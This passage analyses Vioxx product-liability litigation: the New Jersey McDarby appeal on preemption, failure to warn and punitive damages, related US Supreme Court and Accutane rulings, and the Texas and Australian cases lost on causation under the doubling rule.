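Merck also challenged the trial judge's rulings on evidence. She had excluded an April 2005 memorandum in which two senior FDA officials concluded that the data best fitted a raised heart risk from all NSAIDs, not just COX-2 inhibitors. She had offered to admit it if Merck called an expert who had reviewed the trials and could defend that view. She had also let the jury hear an estimate by David Graham and colleagues that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 144,000 extra heart attacks. The appeal judges found no error serious enough for a new trial. The memorandum would have helped Merck argue that Vioxx was no worse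 than its rivals, but a company still has to warn about a risk that its product shares with others.

### A duty to warn before proof of cause

Merck's most far-reaching argument was preemption, the doctrine that federal law can displace a state-law claim. The FDA decides what a drug label may contain. Merck argued that if a state jury can then punish a company for using that label, the company faces conflicting orders.

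The judges replied that the orders did not conflict. The federal rule in force at the time required a company to add a warning "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of an association" between the drug and a serious hazard, and it explicitly did not require proof of a causal relationship. New Jersey's courts had imposed much the same duty since 1984. A jury that found against Merck for failing to warn was therefore enforcing a duty that federal law already imposed.

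A second rule, the "changes being effected" procedure, gave Merck a way to comply without waiting for the FDA. A company could add or strengthen a warning, tell the FDA and start using the new label at once. If the FDA later rejected the change, the company only had to stop using that label. The judges noted that the FDA had never taken enforcement action against a company for strengthening a warning. The FDA had also stated in 1979 that its labelling rules did not stop companies from writing to doctors about possible dangers.

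This standard greatly weakened the naproxen hypothesis as a legal defence. Merck could correctly say in 2000 that no one had proved Vioxx caused heart attacks, but its duty to warn began before such proof existed. Harlan Krumholz, one of the patients' experts, testified that Merck should have added a warning after VIGOR even though the trial was not definitive, because a fivefold difference mattered to anyone deciding whether to take the drug. The judges considered it "immaterial" whether FitzGerald's explanation of the risk was right, and added that Merck's failure to run a heart trial had probably helped keep the cause uncertain.

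Merck could still have argued that VIGOR showed an association only in comparison with naproxen. That would have been a good reason to describe the heart result carefully on the label, with both explanations, as Merck had done for the FDA, rather than leave it off.

Merck had wanted Lisa Rarick, a former FDA official, to testify that the agency would have rejected a label change made without its approval. In her view, VIGOR needed a full review first, because the study was complex and had tested Vioxx at an unapproved long-term dose in patients for whom the FDA had not yet approved the drug. The trial judge excluded this testimony as speculation. The appeal judges accepted that Rarick was probably right about adding all of VIGOR, including its favourable stomach results. But the patients' lawyers had argued that Merck should have added a heart warning alone, without waiting for approval.

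Merck also relied on a 2006 statement by the FDA that its approval of a label preempts conflicting state law. The statement reversed the FDA's long-standing policy, and the agency had published it in the preamble to a new labelling rule without first asking for public comment. The judges treated the statement as an opinion with no power to bar lawsuits. They pointed out that when Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over labels in 2007, it specified that manufacturers were still responsible for updating them.

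### Wyeth v. Levine and Merck v. Albrecht

Lawyers who defend drug companies hoped the preemption ruling would not last. On the Drug and Device Law blog, Herrmann (2008) complained that the judges had rejected a federal appeals court's contrary view without much analysis, and pointed out that the US Supreme Court was about to settle the question. Herrmann's co-blogger Bexis reported that the New Jersey Supreme Court had agreed to hear Merck's appeal, but only on whether federal law barred the warning claim.

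The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* in March 2009. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of an arm after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method, and a Vermont jury had found the drug's FDA-approved warning inadequate. The justices upheld her award by six votes to three. They held that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times" and that Wyeth could have strengthened its warning through the same procedure the New Jersey judges had relied on. But a claim would fail if there was clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

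Two months later the New Jersey Supreme Court dismissed Merck's appeal, which left McDarby's compensation in place. Its one-sentence order, *McDarby v. Merck & Co* (2009), gave *Wyeth* as the reason.

The exception for clear evidence left manufacturers a possible defense. Ellison and Martin (2009), two lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, called the *Wyeth* ruling fact-specific and thought companies could learn from it how they might avoid the same result. Merck itself brought the appeal that defined the exception, *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019). Hundreds of patients had blamed its bone drug Fosamax for unusual thigh fractures. Merck had asked the FDA to let it add a warning about "stress fractures", and the FDA had refused that wording.

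The Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, must decide whether such a refusal bars a claim. The manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA refused to approve the warning and told the manufacturer so through an official action with legal force. After the Fosamax suits returned to the lower courts, a federal appeals court allowed them to continue in September 2024. It thought the FDA might have objected only to Merck's wording.

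Merck could hardly have met this test over Vioxx. An expert's prediction of what the FDA would have done, such as Rarick's, cannot replace an actual refusal. In October 2001 the FDA had even proposed a heart warning, which Merck turned down. Merck would have a somewhat better argument about the period after April 2002, when the FDA had accepted milder wording, but accepting a milder label is different from refusing a company's request for a stronger one.

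The labelling rules have also changed in ways that favour manufacturers. For newer drugs, the FDA now requires a warning when there is reasonable evidence of a *causal* association, though it still doesn't require definite proof. Merck would have had more room to argue that VIGOR didn't meet that standard, since naproxen might have explained part of the difference, but the company also knew of a plausible mechanism by which Vioxx could cause clots. Since 2008, manufacturers have been allowed to change labels without prior approval only on the basis of newly acquired information.

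### Overcoming the FDA's approval

Even without preemption, Merck had an advantage under New Jersey law. Under the state's Product Liability Act of 1987, courts presume that an FDA-approved warning is adequate unless the claimant rebuts that presumption. Most other states have no such rule. The legislature did not specify how a claimant could rebut the presumption, and the state's highest court made this difficult in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), writing that compliance with FDA standards should be "virtually dispositive" unless the manufacturer had deliberately concealed or failed to disclose harmful effects it learned of later.

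Merck argued that this ended the matter, because it had sent the VIGOR results to the FDA. The judges recognized a second way to rebut the presumption, proof of "economically-driven manipulation of the post-market regulatory process", and rested the compensation award on that rather than on any claim that Merck had deceived the agency.

David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, and David Vladeck, a law professor, argued in a 2008 article that the FDA's knowledge of a drug, relative to everyone else's, is greatest on the day it approves the drug. Afterwards many more people take the drug and new risks appear. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA could not order a new warning or a new trial and had to negotiate. Sandra Kweder of the FDA told the Senate that Merck had "rejected many of our proposals" for the Vioxx label, and that the FDA had rejected most of Merck's. A negotiated label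 partly reflects what the company would accept, so the FDA's approval is weaker evidence that the warning is adequate.

The judges then considered the two Vioxx labels separately. They held that the jury could find the 1999 label, which did not mention heart risks, inadequate at least from 9 March 2000, the date of Scolnick's email about the heart events in VIGOR. For the 2002 label, they relied on Merck's resistance to a heart warning in the Warnings section and on evidence that it did so to protect sales. They attributed the milder label that resulted to the "dominant power of drug companies" in the negotiations.

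The judges' reasoning is more convincing for the first label, which was out of date, than for the 2002 label, which the FDA approved after making its own assessment of VIGOR and ADVANTAGE. The judges also overstated the agreement against Merck. They wrote that the FDA's advisory committee and reviewers all thought a warning was appropriate, but the committee had asked for VIGOR's data to appear on the label and had found their meaning unclear. The FDA did have power over Merck, since it could have moved to withdraw its approval or taken the company to court for misbranding. But those were drastic steps against a drug that helped many patients, and Merck could hold out for months.

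Herrmann called this the ruling's "one truly unhappy result" on state law. He wrote that it was "not quite clear" what a claimant would have to prove. His criticism was fair, because the law required companies to negotiate their labels with the FDA, and every company has a financial interest in the outcome. Without a clearer test, a jury might call any hard bargaining "manipulation". Herrmann also noted that the judges had not decided whether the powers the FDA gained in 2007 made the exception unnecessary. He joked about how much the judges had relied on Kessler and Vladeck's article, but the US Supreme Court cited it in *Wyeth* the following year.

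### Where the line fell in the Accutane case

Ten years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court answered most of this criticism in *In re Accutane Litigation* (2018). The case concerned 532 people who had taken Roche's acne drug Accutane and developed inflammatory bowel disease. Only 18 of them lived in New Jersey, but the court applied New Jersey law to all the cases because a single judge was handling them together. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business legal group, noted that Roche's manufacture and labelling of the drug in the state also mattered.

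The court confirmed the exception from the McDarby case, which it had already recognized in 2012, and added a third. A claimant can now overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

1. The manufacturer deliberately concealed harmful effects that it learned of after approval, or did not disclose them.
2. It manipulated the regulatory process after approval for economic reasons.
3. It knew or should have known from new information that the drug had a causal association with a significant hazard, and it did not update the label as federal rules require. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally use.

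The third route matters most for a company that shares its data but leaves its label unchanged, because the claimant does not have to prove a motive. A company that updates its warnings reasonably and promptly keeps the presumption's protection.

The court also explained that the 2007 reforms had not solved the problem, because the FDA now had the power to order label changes but still lacked the resources to monitor every drug. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that the FDA had missed its review deadlines for more than half of the submissions related to about 1,400 studies of drugs already on sale.

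The court nevertheless dismissed all 532 Accutane cases. On the label, Roche told doctors that Accutane "has been associated with" inflammatory bowel disease, listed the symptoms and advised patients who had them to stop taking the drug. The plaintiffs wanted the label to say "causes". The court held that doctors understand that an association may be causal. It found no evidence that Roche had avoided a warning to protect sales. Roche adopted stronger wording when the FDA recommended it.

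This makes the word "manipulation" somewhat clearer. A profit motive was not enough, since the court said it would have been surprising if Roche's marketing staff had not wanted Accutane to make money. One damaging document was not enough either. In a Roche report from 2000, a physician described Accutane as "causally associated" with the disease, but nothing showed what the comment was based on or that others at the company agreed. The McDarby jury had seen repeated emails from Merck's head of research, sales forecasts tied to the label's wording, and a record of Merck fighting the warning that the FDA had drafted. The *Accutane* court did not say how much less evidence would be enough.

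### Punitive damages and fraud on the FDA

New Jersey's Product Liability Act generally bars punitive damages, money awarded to punish a defendant on top of compensation, when the FDA has approved the drug. It makes an exception for a manufacturer that "knowingly withheld or misrepresented" important information it was required to give the agency. McDarby's lawyers relied on Merck's 2000 analysis of heart attacks across the Vioxx trials. Merck had left this analysis out of the pooled analysis it sent the FDA in January 2001. The jury found that the exception applied and awarded $9 million in punitive damages.

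The appeal judges overturned the award without deciding whether the jury was right about the facts. They followed *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*, a 2001 US Supreme Court ruling. Patients injured by bone screws in their spines had sued a consulting company, claiming that it had deceived the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted such claims. It reasoned that policing fraud against a federal agency is traditionally a federal task, and that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish lies. Private suits, it said, could interfere with the agency's decisions about when to use those powers.

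*Buckman* did not obviously settle McDarby's case, because he was suing over Merck's duty to warn his doctor, not a duty to the FDA. In 2006 a federal appeals court in New York had relied on that distinction to let similar claims proceed in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert*. Those claims arose under Michigan law, which shields companies from liability for FDA-approved drugs unless they deceived the agency. The court held that patients who proved deception were still bringing an ordinary injury claim.

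The New Jersey judges distinguished punitive damages from compensation. Compensation repairs a patient's loss, while punitive damages serve society's interest in deterring bad conduct, which under this statute meant deceiving the FDA. The judges therefore reasoned that a patient who sought punitive damages was doing the agency's job of policing fraud against it. The argument is reasonable but open to dispute, since a patient still had to prove an injury before a jury could consider punishing the company. Courts had already split over Michigan's law. According to a summary of drug liability law by the North Carolina General Assembly, another federal appeals court held in 2004 that the Michigan law's exception was preempted where a state court would have to find fraud on the FDA. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2008 but divided four to four and left it unresolved.

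Oddly, Merck had to compensate McDarby in a case built largely on evidence it had shared with the FDA, but was not punished over evidence that a jury found it had withheld. The FDA itself could still have acted against Merck, but McDarby could not force it to.

Even if the judges had rejected the preemption argument, they would have ordered a new trial on punitive damages. The trial judge had told jurors they could use those damages to deter other companies as well as Merck, which New Jersey law did not allow.

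Herrmann welcomed this part of the ruling as the end of punitive damages in most New Jersey drug cases. Ellen Relkin, McDarby's lawyer, praised the "robust affirmance" of the compensation and said she might appeal on the punitive award, according to KFF Health News' *Appeals Courts Overturn Two Verdicts, Judgment on Award Payment in Vioxx Lawsuits*. But the state's highest court had agreed to consider only Merck's question about warnings, so the ruling on punitive damages still stood when the appeal ended. *Wyeth* did not weaken it either, because the justices in that case distinguished claims of fraud on an agency from claims about health and safety. *Albrecht* dealt only with warnings.

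### Misled buyers, healthy users and insurers

The court also overturned the consumer fraud awards, which left Cona with no award. The Product Liability Act covers any claim for harm caused by a product, "irrespective of the theory underlying the claim". Cona's lawyers had said their case was about a company that knew of a heart risk and hid it from doctors, but the judges considered that a failure-to-warn claim. If they allowed such claims as consumer fraud, most people who sued over a missing warning could demand triple damages and lawyers' fees, which the legislature had not authorized.

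The legal reasoning is sound, but the appeal ruling ruled out the type of claim that best fitted Merck's selective presentation of its data. The jury had found that Merck misled doctors and suppressed information. After the appeal, a patient could recover damages for that conduct only by proving that Vioxx had caused a physical injury.

A week later the New Jersey Supreme Court confirmed the point in *Sinclair v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (2008). The plaintiffs had taken Vioxx for at least six weeks in a row and had no known injury. They wanted Merck to pay for tests that might reveal "silent" heart attacks, which cause damage without obvious symptoms. In earlier cases the court had made polluters and asbestos companies pay for medical monitoring. But the Product Liability Act defines harm as "personal physical illness, injury or death", and the court read "physical" as applying to injury as well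 as illness, which ruled out their claim. It told the plaintiffs to ask the legislature for a broader definition.

The court also refused to let the plaintiffs use the Consumer Fraud Act instead. Rose and Feinblatt (2008) observed that the court had only begun that year to clarify how the two acts fit together, although both had been in force since 1987. The vote was five to one, according to Drug Store News' *Merck wins liability ruling in N.J. Vioxx case*. The decision left users with a practical difficulty, since some might have needed the tests to find out whether they had an injury to sue over.

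A union's health fund sued Merck on different grounds, arguing that the company's marketing had led the fund and others to pay too much for Vioxx. The fund sought to represent every private health insurer and benefit plan in the country, and two lower courts allowed it to. The fund's lawyer, Christopher Seeger, estimated that a loss could have cost Merck $15 billion to $18 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck wins N.J. Vioxx ruling on class-action suit*.

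In September 2007 the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the nationwide class in *International Union of Operating Engineers Local No. 68 Welfare Fund v. Merck* (2007). Each plan relied on its own specialists to decide how to cover Vioxx, and their decisions differed. Some gave it preferred status, while others paid for it only after cheaper drugs had failed. Some changed their coverage as new safety information appeared. The court therefore could not assume that Merck's statements had affected all the plans in the same way. The plans also had the money to sue individually, and their claims were large enough to make doing so worthwhile.

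The fund had hoped to avoid the problem by having one expert estimate how far Merck's marketing had raised the price of Vioxx for everyone. The court compared this to "fraud on the market", the theory that a deception harms all buyers through the price, whether or not each of them relied on it. New Jersey accepted that theory only in federal securities cases, so Merck's shareholders could use it but the insurers that had paid for the drug could not.

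## Ernst, Garza and Peterson: proving that Vioxx caused a heart attack

John McDarby kept his $4.5 million because a New Jersey jury had found both that Merck failed to warn his doctor and that Vioxx contributed to his heart attack. Three other claimants, two in Texas and one in Australia, won at trial with much the same evidence about Merck's conduct. They lost on appeal between 2008 and 2011 because they could not prove that the drug had caused the injuries.

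A heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other, which made the claimants' cases hard to prove. Celermajer, a cardiologist who testified for Merck in the Australian case, said there was "no footprint of Vioxx", according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia) Pty Ltd v Peterson* (2011). Claimants therefore have to reason from studies of thousands of people to what happened to one. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, in *Differential Etiology*, explain that such studies can establish general causation, but a claimant must also prove specific causation.

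### How the doubling rule works

A civil claimant has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and many American judges treat this as a probability above one half. The doubling rule turns a study's relative risk into that probability.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of people who do not take a drug have a heart attack over some period, and that the drug multiplies the risk by RR. Then RR × *p* of the people who take it have one. Of these, *p* would have had a heart attack anyway, so the drug accounts for the rest. As a share of all heart attacks among people on the drug, that is:

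(RR × *p* − *p*) / (RR × *p*) = (RR − 1) / RR

The background risk *p* cancels out, so the share depends only on the relative risk. The share is one third when RR is 1.5, one half when RR is 2, and 80% when RR is 5. It exceeds one half only when RR is above 2.

The Supreme Court of Texas, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al*, gave an example that it called oversimplified. In it, a disease occurs in 6 of every 1,000 people who do not take a drug. If 9 of every 1,000 people on the drug get the disease, the drug explains only 3 of the 9 cases, so any one of them probably has another cause. At 12 per 1,000, the drug explains 6 of the 12, so a given case is equally likely to have come from the drug or from another cause. The drug is the more likely cause only when the rate is above 12 per 1,000.

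The formula gives the right probability for a particular person only if several things are true. The measured ratio has to reflect the drug's real effect rather than chance or a biased study. The comparison group has to show what would have happened without the drug, which is doubtful for VIGOR if naproxen prevented some heart attacks. The claimant has to resemble the people in the study in dose, length of use and health.

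The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the drug adds new heart attacks instead of bringing forward ones that would have come later. If Vioxx gave a man in 2003 the heart attack he would otherwise have had in 2006, it injured him, but a long study might count one heart attack either way. The formula would then understate the share of users the drug harmed. This may matter for Vioxx because Harper, a cardiologist who testified for the claimant in the Australian case, thought the drug could both cause heart attacks and hasten them.

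### Ernst and the missing clot

Bob Ernst, a 59-year-old Texan who exercised regularly, took 25 mg of Vioxx a day for tendinitis in his hands. In May 2001, after nearly eight months on the drug, he died suddenly in the night. His widow Carol's suit was the first Vioxx case to go to trial, according to Scrip's *Merck gets another Vioxx verdict tossed* (2008). In 2005 the jury awarded her $253.4 million, including $229 million in punitive damages, as Horvitz & Levy's *Merck Wins Appellate Reversals in Two Vioxx Cases* (2008) reports. Texas caps punitive damages, so the trial judge cut the total to $26.1 million, of which about $1.65 million was punitive.

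The jury had heard a great deal about Merck's conduct. Merck had trained sales representatives with a game called "Dodge Ball Vioxx" and used a video to teach them to answer "That is not true" if a doctor asked whether the drug caused heart attacks. A Stanford professor, James Fries, had written to Merck's president complaining of "damage control by intimidation" against a researcher who criticized Vioxx. When a stock analyst questioned the naproxen hypothesis, Scolnick wrote to a colleague that he would "boil him in oil".

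The Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals recounted all this but did not rely on it to decide the case. It reversed the verdict on 29 May 2008, the same day as the McDarby ruling, and replaced its opinion a year later without changing the result. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Carol A. Ernst* (2009), the judges accepted that there was some evidence Vioxx could cause clots at certain doses and lengths of use. But they held that no reasonable jury could find that a clot had killed Ernst, so they did not need to review the jury's findings of negligence and malice.

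The autopsy report gave the cause of death as an abnormal heart rhythm due to narrowed arteries. Such a rhythm can follow a clot or occur without one. The trial judge had excluded the theory that Vioxx causes heart deaths without clots, because he considered it scientifically unreliable, so Carol Ernst had to show that there had been a clot. Maria Araneta, who performed the autopsy, had found neither a clot nor a ruptured fatty deposit in an artery, the usual cause of such clots.

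Araneta testified that a clot might have dissolved, broken up during attempts to revive Ernst, or been too small to see. She leaned towards thinking that he had had a heart attack. Thomas Wheeler, a pathologist testifying for Merck, called the idea that chest compressions had dislodged a clot "a preposterous notion". He argued that compressions could not have squeezed a clot out of Ernst's arteries, which were so hard that Araneta had to soften them before she could cut them. The appeal judges considered Araneta's explanations speculation.

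Their reading of the physical evidence was reasonable, but it required evidence that sudden deaths rarely leave. The experts agreed that heart muscle takes six to eighteen hours to show damage. Ernst died within about an hour, so the autopsy could not have confirmed a heart attack even if he had had one. The absence of a clot was better evidence for Merck, because Wheeler had examined thin slices of the arteries and thought a clot would have been visible.

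If trials had shown that Vioxx more than doubled the rate of sudden deaths like Ernst's, the drug would have been the more likely cause of his death however it acted, even without a visible clot. But the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals required proof that Ernst had suffered the kind of event the trials linked to Vioxx. It also required proof that other plausible causes could be excluded, and no expert had ruled out his narrowed arteries.

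### Garza and the studies that did not fit

Leonel Garza, 71, had a much longer medical history, with a heart attack twenty years earlier, then a quadruple bypass and a stent. In the spring of 2001 his cardiologist gave him 25 mg Vioxx tablets for pain in his arm, and he died of a probable heart attack 25 days later. In April 2006 a jury awarded his family $32 million, which fell to about $7.75 million under the Texas cap, according to an Associated Press story in The Washington Times (2008).

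An appeals court in San Antonio ruled for Merck in May 2008 because the family had not ruled out Garza's existing heart disease as the cause, as SCOTXblog's *Texas Court Overturns Vioxx Ruling* explains. The same court later accepted the family's evidence on cause but ordered a new trial because of juror misconduct. Merck appealed again, and the Supreme Court of Texas ended the case in its favour in August 2011.

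In *Garza*, the Texas Supreme Court applied *Havner*, its 1997 ruling on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Under *Havner*, claimants who rely on population studies need at least two that show a statistically significant doubling of the risk. The claimants must also resemble the people studied and exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty. The family argued that *Havner* was meant for weaker observational studies, in which researchers do not decide who takes the drug. The court agreed that randomized trials are more reliable, but said that a trial's reliability does not increase the size of the effect it finds.

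| Study | Relative risk on Vioxx | Why it did not count |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | About 5 for heart attacks, compared with naproxen | Patients took 50 mg a day for a median of nine months |
| Merck's pooled analysis of 2000 | 2.02 (1.14 to 3.55) for heart attacks, compared with other NSAIDs | Mixed doses and lengths of use; 1.19 (0.60 to 2.35) without VIGOR |
| APPROVe | 1.92 for clotting events, compared with placebo | Below 2, in a three-year trial |
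| VICTOR | Over 3 for clotting events | Might qualify, but a second study was needed |
| ADVANTAGE and protocol 090 | Above 2 | Not statistically significant |

The court called the pooled analysis's figure of 2.02 significant, which shows that by a significant doubling it meant a ratio above 2 with a confidence interval that excluded 1. The interval starts at 1.14, far below a doubling of the risk. By the formula, it is compatible with Vioxx causing anything from 12% to 72% of the heart attacks among its users. A ratio close to 2, whether above or below, is therefore weak evidence about whether the drug was the more likely cause.

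VIGOR clearly showed a large difference, but the Supreme Court of Texas said it "suggests nothing at all about significantly lesser exposure". That is too strong, because a high dose that greatly raises a risk gives some reason to suspect a lower dose, particularly when there is a plausible mechanism. But the family's case depended on how large the risk was at half the dose after 25 days, and VIGOR could not show that.

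The court was less careful with APPROVe. It compared two of the trial's categories, one with a ratio above 2 and one with a ratio of 1.92, and relied on the lower figure. The Australian judges reported a ratio of 2.53 (confidence interval 1.11 to 6.28) for heart attacks alone, and a heart attack killed Garza. The Texas court also noted that the difference became significant only after 18 months, but didn't mention that the medical journal had in 2006 withdrawn the claims that the first 18 months were safe. Neither point would have saved the family's case, because the trial tested three years of daily use and Garza took Vioxx for 25 days, but the choice of category could decide another case.

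The family's best study was VICTOR, a trial in patients with bowel cancer. Their only evidence of its results was an email with two charts and some brief testimony. The court assumed that VICTOR might be good enough but ruled that one study could not prove the case alone. Requiring two studies guards against a chance result, but when a company stops its trials because the drug looks dangerous, later claimants may never have a second study to cite.

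### General and specific causation in Garza

The most common criticism of the ruling is that the court applied the doubling rule to the wrong kind of causation. The rule's derivation gives the probability that the drug caused one person's heart attack, which is a question of specific causation, but the court called a doubling a "threshold requirement" for proving general causation.

Schachtman Law's *Confusion Over Causation in Texas* (2011) objects that a drug can cause an injury without doubling its risk. Smoking, for example, causes heart disease but less than doubles the risk. The blog accepts that it is sensible to require a high risk ratio in observational studies, where bias may produce a small difference, but sees less reason to require one in randomized trials. It otherwise approves of the decision and dismisses the mistaken passage as an aside, since no one seriously doubted that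 Vioxx could cause heart attacks at high doses over long periods.

The objection is right, but the passage is hard to treat as an aside, because the court said it was "constrained to hold" that the family had no reliable evidence of general causation, and gave judgment for Merck on that ground. Read more charitably, the court was asking whether 25 mg of Vioxx for 25 days can cause a heart attack in anyone. That is a question of general causation, and the evidence on it was poor. But if such use raised the risk by 30%, the answer would be yes, and the doubling rule would still bar a claimant from proving it.

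### What the Australian trial judge found

Graeme Peterson's case came closer to success. He took Vioxx for arthritic back pain from May 2001 and had a serious heart attack in December 2003, in his early fifties. He sued Merck and its Australian company in a group action on behalf of other users. Judge Jessup of the Federal Court of Australia summarized his findings in *Peterson v Merck Sharpe & Dohme (Aust) Pty Ltd* (2010).

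Jessup relied mainly on APPROVe in finding that Vioxx about doubled the risk of heart attack across the population. He thought Merck could not have known this until September 2004, and he accepted that naproxen might have protected patients in VIGOR. But VIGOR was still "a worrisome and important signal". The Australian company should have told Peterson's doctor, John Dickman, about it, and its representatives should not have stressed the drug's safety to him.

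The company amended its official information for doctors in November 2001. Jessup thought the new wording was adequate, but he held that the company's earlier silence and its emphasis on safety were misleading. According to Crikey, he accused it of making "every effort to render inconspicuous" the possibility that Vioxx promoted clots.

These findings did not help Peterson. Dickman considered him at mild to moderate risk of heart trouble and had seen Vioxx work well in other patients. Jessup concluded that, even with a proper warning, Dickman would have described the extra risk as fairly low, and that Peterson, whose stomach had reacted badly to older painkillers, would have taken the drug anyway. McDarby's doctor, by contrast, had testified that a warning would have stopped him from prescribing Vioxx.

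Peterson also sued under consumer laws that did not require him to prove negligence. Jessup ruled that Vioxx was defective because it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. But he accepted the company's "state of the art" defence, which applies if scientific knowledge at the time of supply could not have revealed the defect. He held that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect in Vioxx before September 2004. Peterson won only on two other consumer claims, that Vioxx was not fit for its purpose and was not of merchantable quality. Jessup awarded him A$330,465.

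Those two claims also required proof that Vioxx had caused the heart attack. Jessup thought the drug had probably made "some material contribution" to the clot by blocking prostacyclin, which restrains clotting. But he could not find that the heart attack would not have happened without Vioxx, because "there is no way of knowing whether it would have".

### Why Peterson lost on appeal

Peterson lost the case because of that sentence. In October 2011 three appeal judges held that Australian law requires a claimant to show that he would not have been injured without the product. Showing that Vioxx contributed to the clot was not enough if the clot might have blocked the artery anyway. The judges also thought the evidence could not have supported a finding that Peterson would have avoided his heart attack without Vioxx. They upheld Jessup's conclusions on the defect and the state-of-the-art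 defence, and agreed with him that the medicines regulator's rules did not replace the ordinary duty of care.

Australian courts do not strictly apply the doubling rule. The judge has to be persuaded that the drug was the cause, and a ratio below 2 can help, as one strand in what an earlier ruling called a "cable" of evidence. In practice Peterson still fell near the American threshold, because a ratio of "about 2" means a probability of about one half that the drug caused the heart attack. The ratios before the court ranged from 2.53 in the original APPROVe data, which implies a probability of 60%, to 1.74 in a pooled analysis, which implies 43%. APPROVe's extended follow-up gave a ratio of 1.94, which implies 48%.

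The Federal Court of Australia gave two further reasons. One of them, that doubling a very small risk does not make the drug a likely source of injury, is mistaken because the background risk cancels out of the formula. If a drug raises the risk of a heart attack from one in a million to two in a million, very few users will have one, but the drug will cause half of those that occur.

Its other reason was that Peterson already had many risk factors. He was an obese former smoker with high blood pressure and unhealthy cholesterol, and Harper estimated his chance of a cardiovascular event at 20–25% over five years. The judges suggested that he might simply have been "the unlucky one in four". Whether this weakens his case depends on how Vioxx combines with other risks.

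If Vioxx doubles a person's existing risk, it raised Peterson's from about 5% a year to 10%, and the chance that it caused his heart attack is one half. If it instead adds the same amount to everyone's risk, the chance is less than 8%. In APPROVe, the heart attack rate was 0.69 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.27 on placebo, so the drug would have added 0.42 percentage points to Peterson's yearly risk, raising it from about 5% to 5.42%.

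The judges did not settle which was closer to the truth. The little evidence they had favoured multiplication. The most vulnerable patients in APPROVe had a relative risk of 9.59 on Vioxx, although the judges considered that sample unrepresentative. The clotting hypothesis also suggests that the drug would be most dangerous to people whose arteries are already damaged. Schachtman Law made the related point about Garza that a higher starting risk does not by itself change the share of cases due to the drug.

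The appeal judges said Vioxx users with no other likely cause of a heart attack might still succeed. That would help the healthiest claimants most, although the drug may have harmed people with heart disease more often. In 2012 Australia's highest court refused to hear Peterson's appeal, suggesting that it doubted he could prove causation, according to Mondaq's *Product Liability* (2012).

King & Wood Mallesons' *Vioxx class action special leave refused* reports that Peterson faced a substantial costs order and that his lawyers announced a loss of A$10 million on the case. The other group members did not have to start again individually. The parties reached a settlement that treated these members alike despite their different circumstances, and asked Jessup to approve it in the Federal Court of Australia's *Peterson v Merck Sharp & Dohme (Aust) Pty Ltd (No 6)* (2013).

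### The case for the doubling rule

The rule follows from the burden of proof. A draft by the American Law Institute (2005), a body of lawyers and judges that restates US law, requires the claimant to prove cause. A claimant cannot do so if the drug probably did not cause the injury, however badly its maker behaved. The Texas judges called the rule a "balance between the needs of our legal system and the limits of science", and a concurring opinion in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific*, an asbestos case in the Supreme Court of Texas, later restated it.

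Dropping the rule would also make companies pay for injuries they did not cause. In the Texas example with 9 cases per 1,000 users, a maker that compensated all nine would pay for three times as many injuries as its drug had caused. Many Vioxx users were elderly and had heart attacks for reasons unrelated to the drug. A court that accepted evidence of misleading marketing as proof of cause would punish the company by awarding money to people it had not injured.

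The rule's weakness is that it awards either full damages or nothing. In APPROVe, 46 people on Vioxx had a confirmed clotting event, compared with about 24 expected at the placebo rate. The drug was therefore probably responsible for about 22 of the 46 events, but with a ratio of 1.92, none of the 46 people could have proved from that figure alone that Vioxx caused theirs. If the ratio had been slightly above 2, all of them could have, including nearly half whom the drug had not harmed. The Australian judges gave this second problem as a reason not to adopt the American rule.

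Courts could instead award each claimant a share of the damages equal to the probability that the drug was responsible. At a ratio of 1.92, that share would be 48%. The company's total payments would then roughly match the harm it had done, although the claimants it had injured would receive too little and the others would receive money they were not owed.

English judges did something similar in 2006 for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. They made each employer liable in proportion to how much it had raised the worker's risk. Parliament overrode them the same year and made each employer liable for the whole loss. The English exception might not have helped Peterson or Garza, because the judges had limited it to cases with a single harmful agent, and both men's heart attacks had several other possible causes.

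### Risks that no one has measured

Garza's family pointed out that Merck had largely excluded people with heart disease from its trials, and argued that the studies therefore missed the patients most likely to be harmed. The court replied that several trials had included some such patients and that "the absence of evidence cannot substitute for evidence".

This is logically correct, since a missing study might have found no risk. But a claimant then loses when the maker has not studied people like him, and the maker usually decides whom to study. A company that suspects the drug is dangerous for some group of patients may be safer in court if it never tests the drug on them. The Texas requirements strengthen the incentive not to test, because the claimant needs two studies at a similar dose and length of use.

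The objection is fairer for some patients than for others. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 65 heart attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. At the placebo rate in APPROVe, about 235,000 people would have to take tablets for 25 days for that many to occur, and no company could reasonably run such a trial. But if the patients had a 5% yearly risk of heart attack, a trial of about 13,000 would be enough. That is larger than VIGOR but smaller than one of Merck's planned cancer trials. Merck had also negotiated over a heart trial in high-risk patients but never ran it.

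Patient records can provide some of the missing evidence without the maker's help. British records that researchers later examined showed a 28% higher risk of heart attack after three to six months of continuous use, which implies that Vioxx caused about 22% of those users' heart attacks. An increase of that size could justify a warning, but it is too small to win a claimant compensation under the doubling rule.

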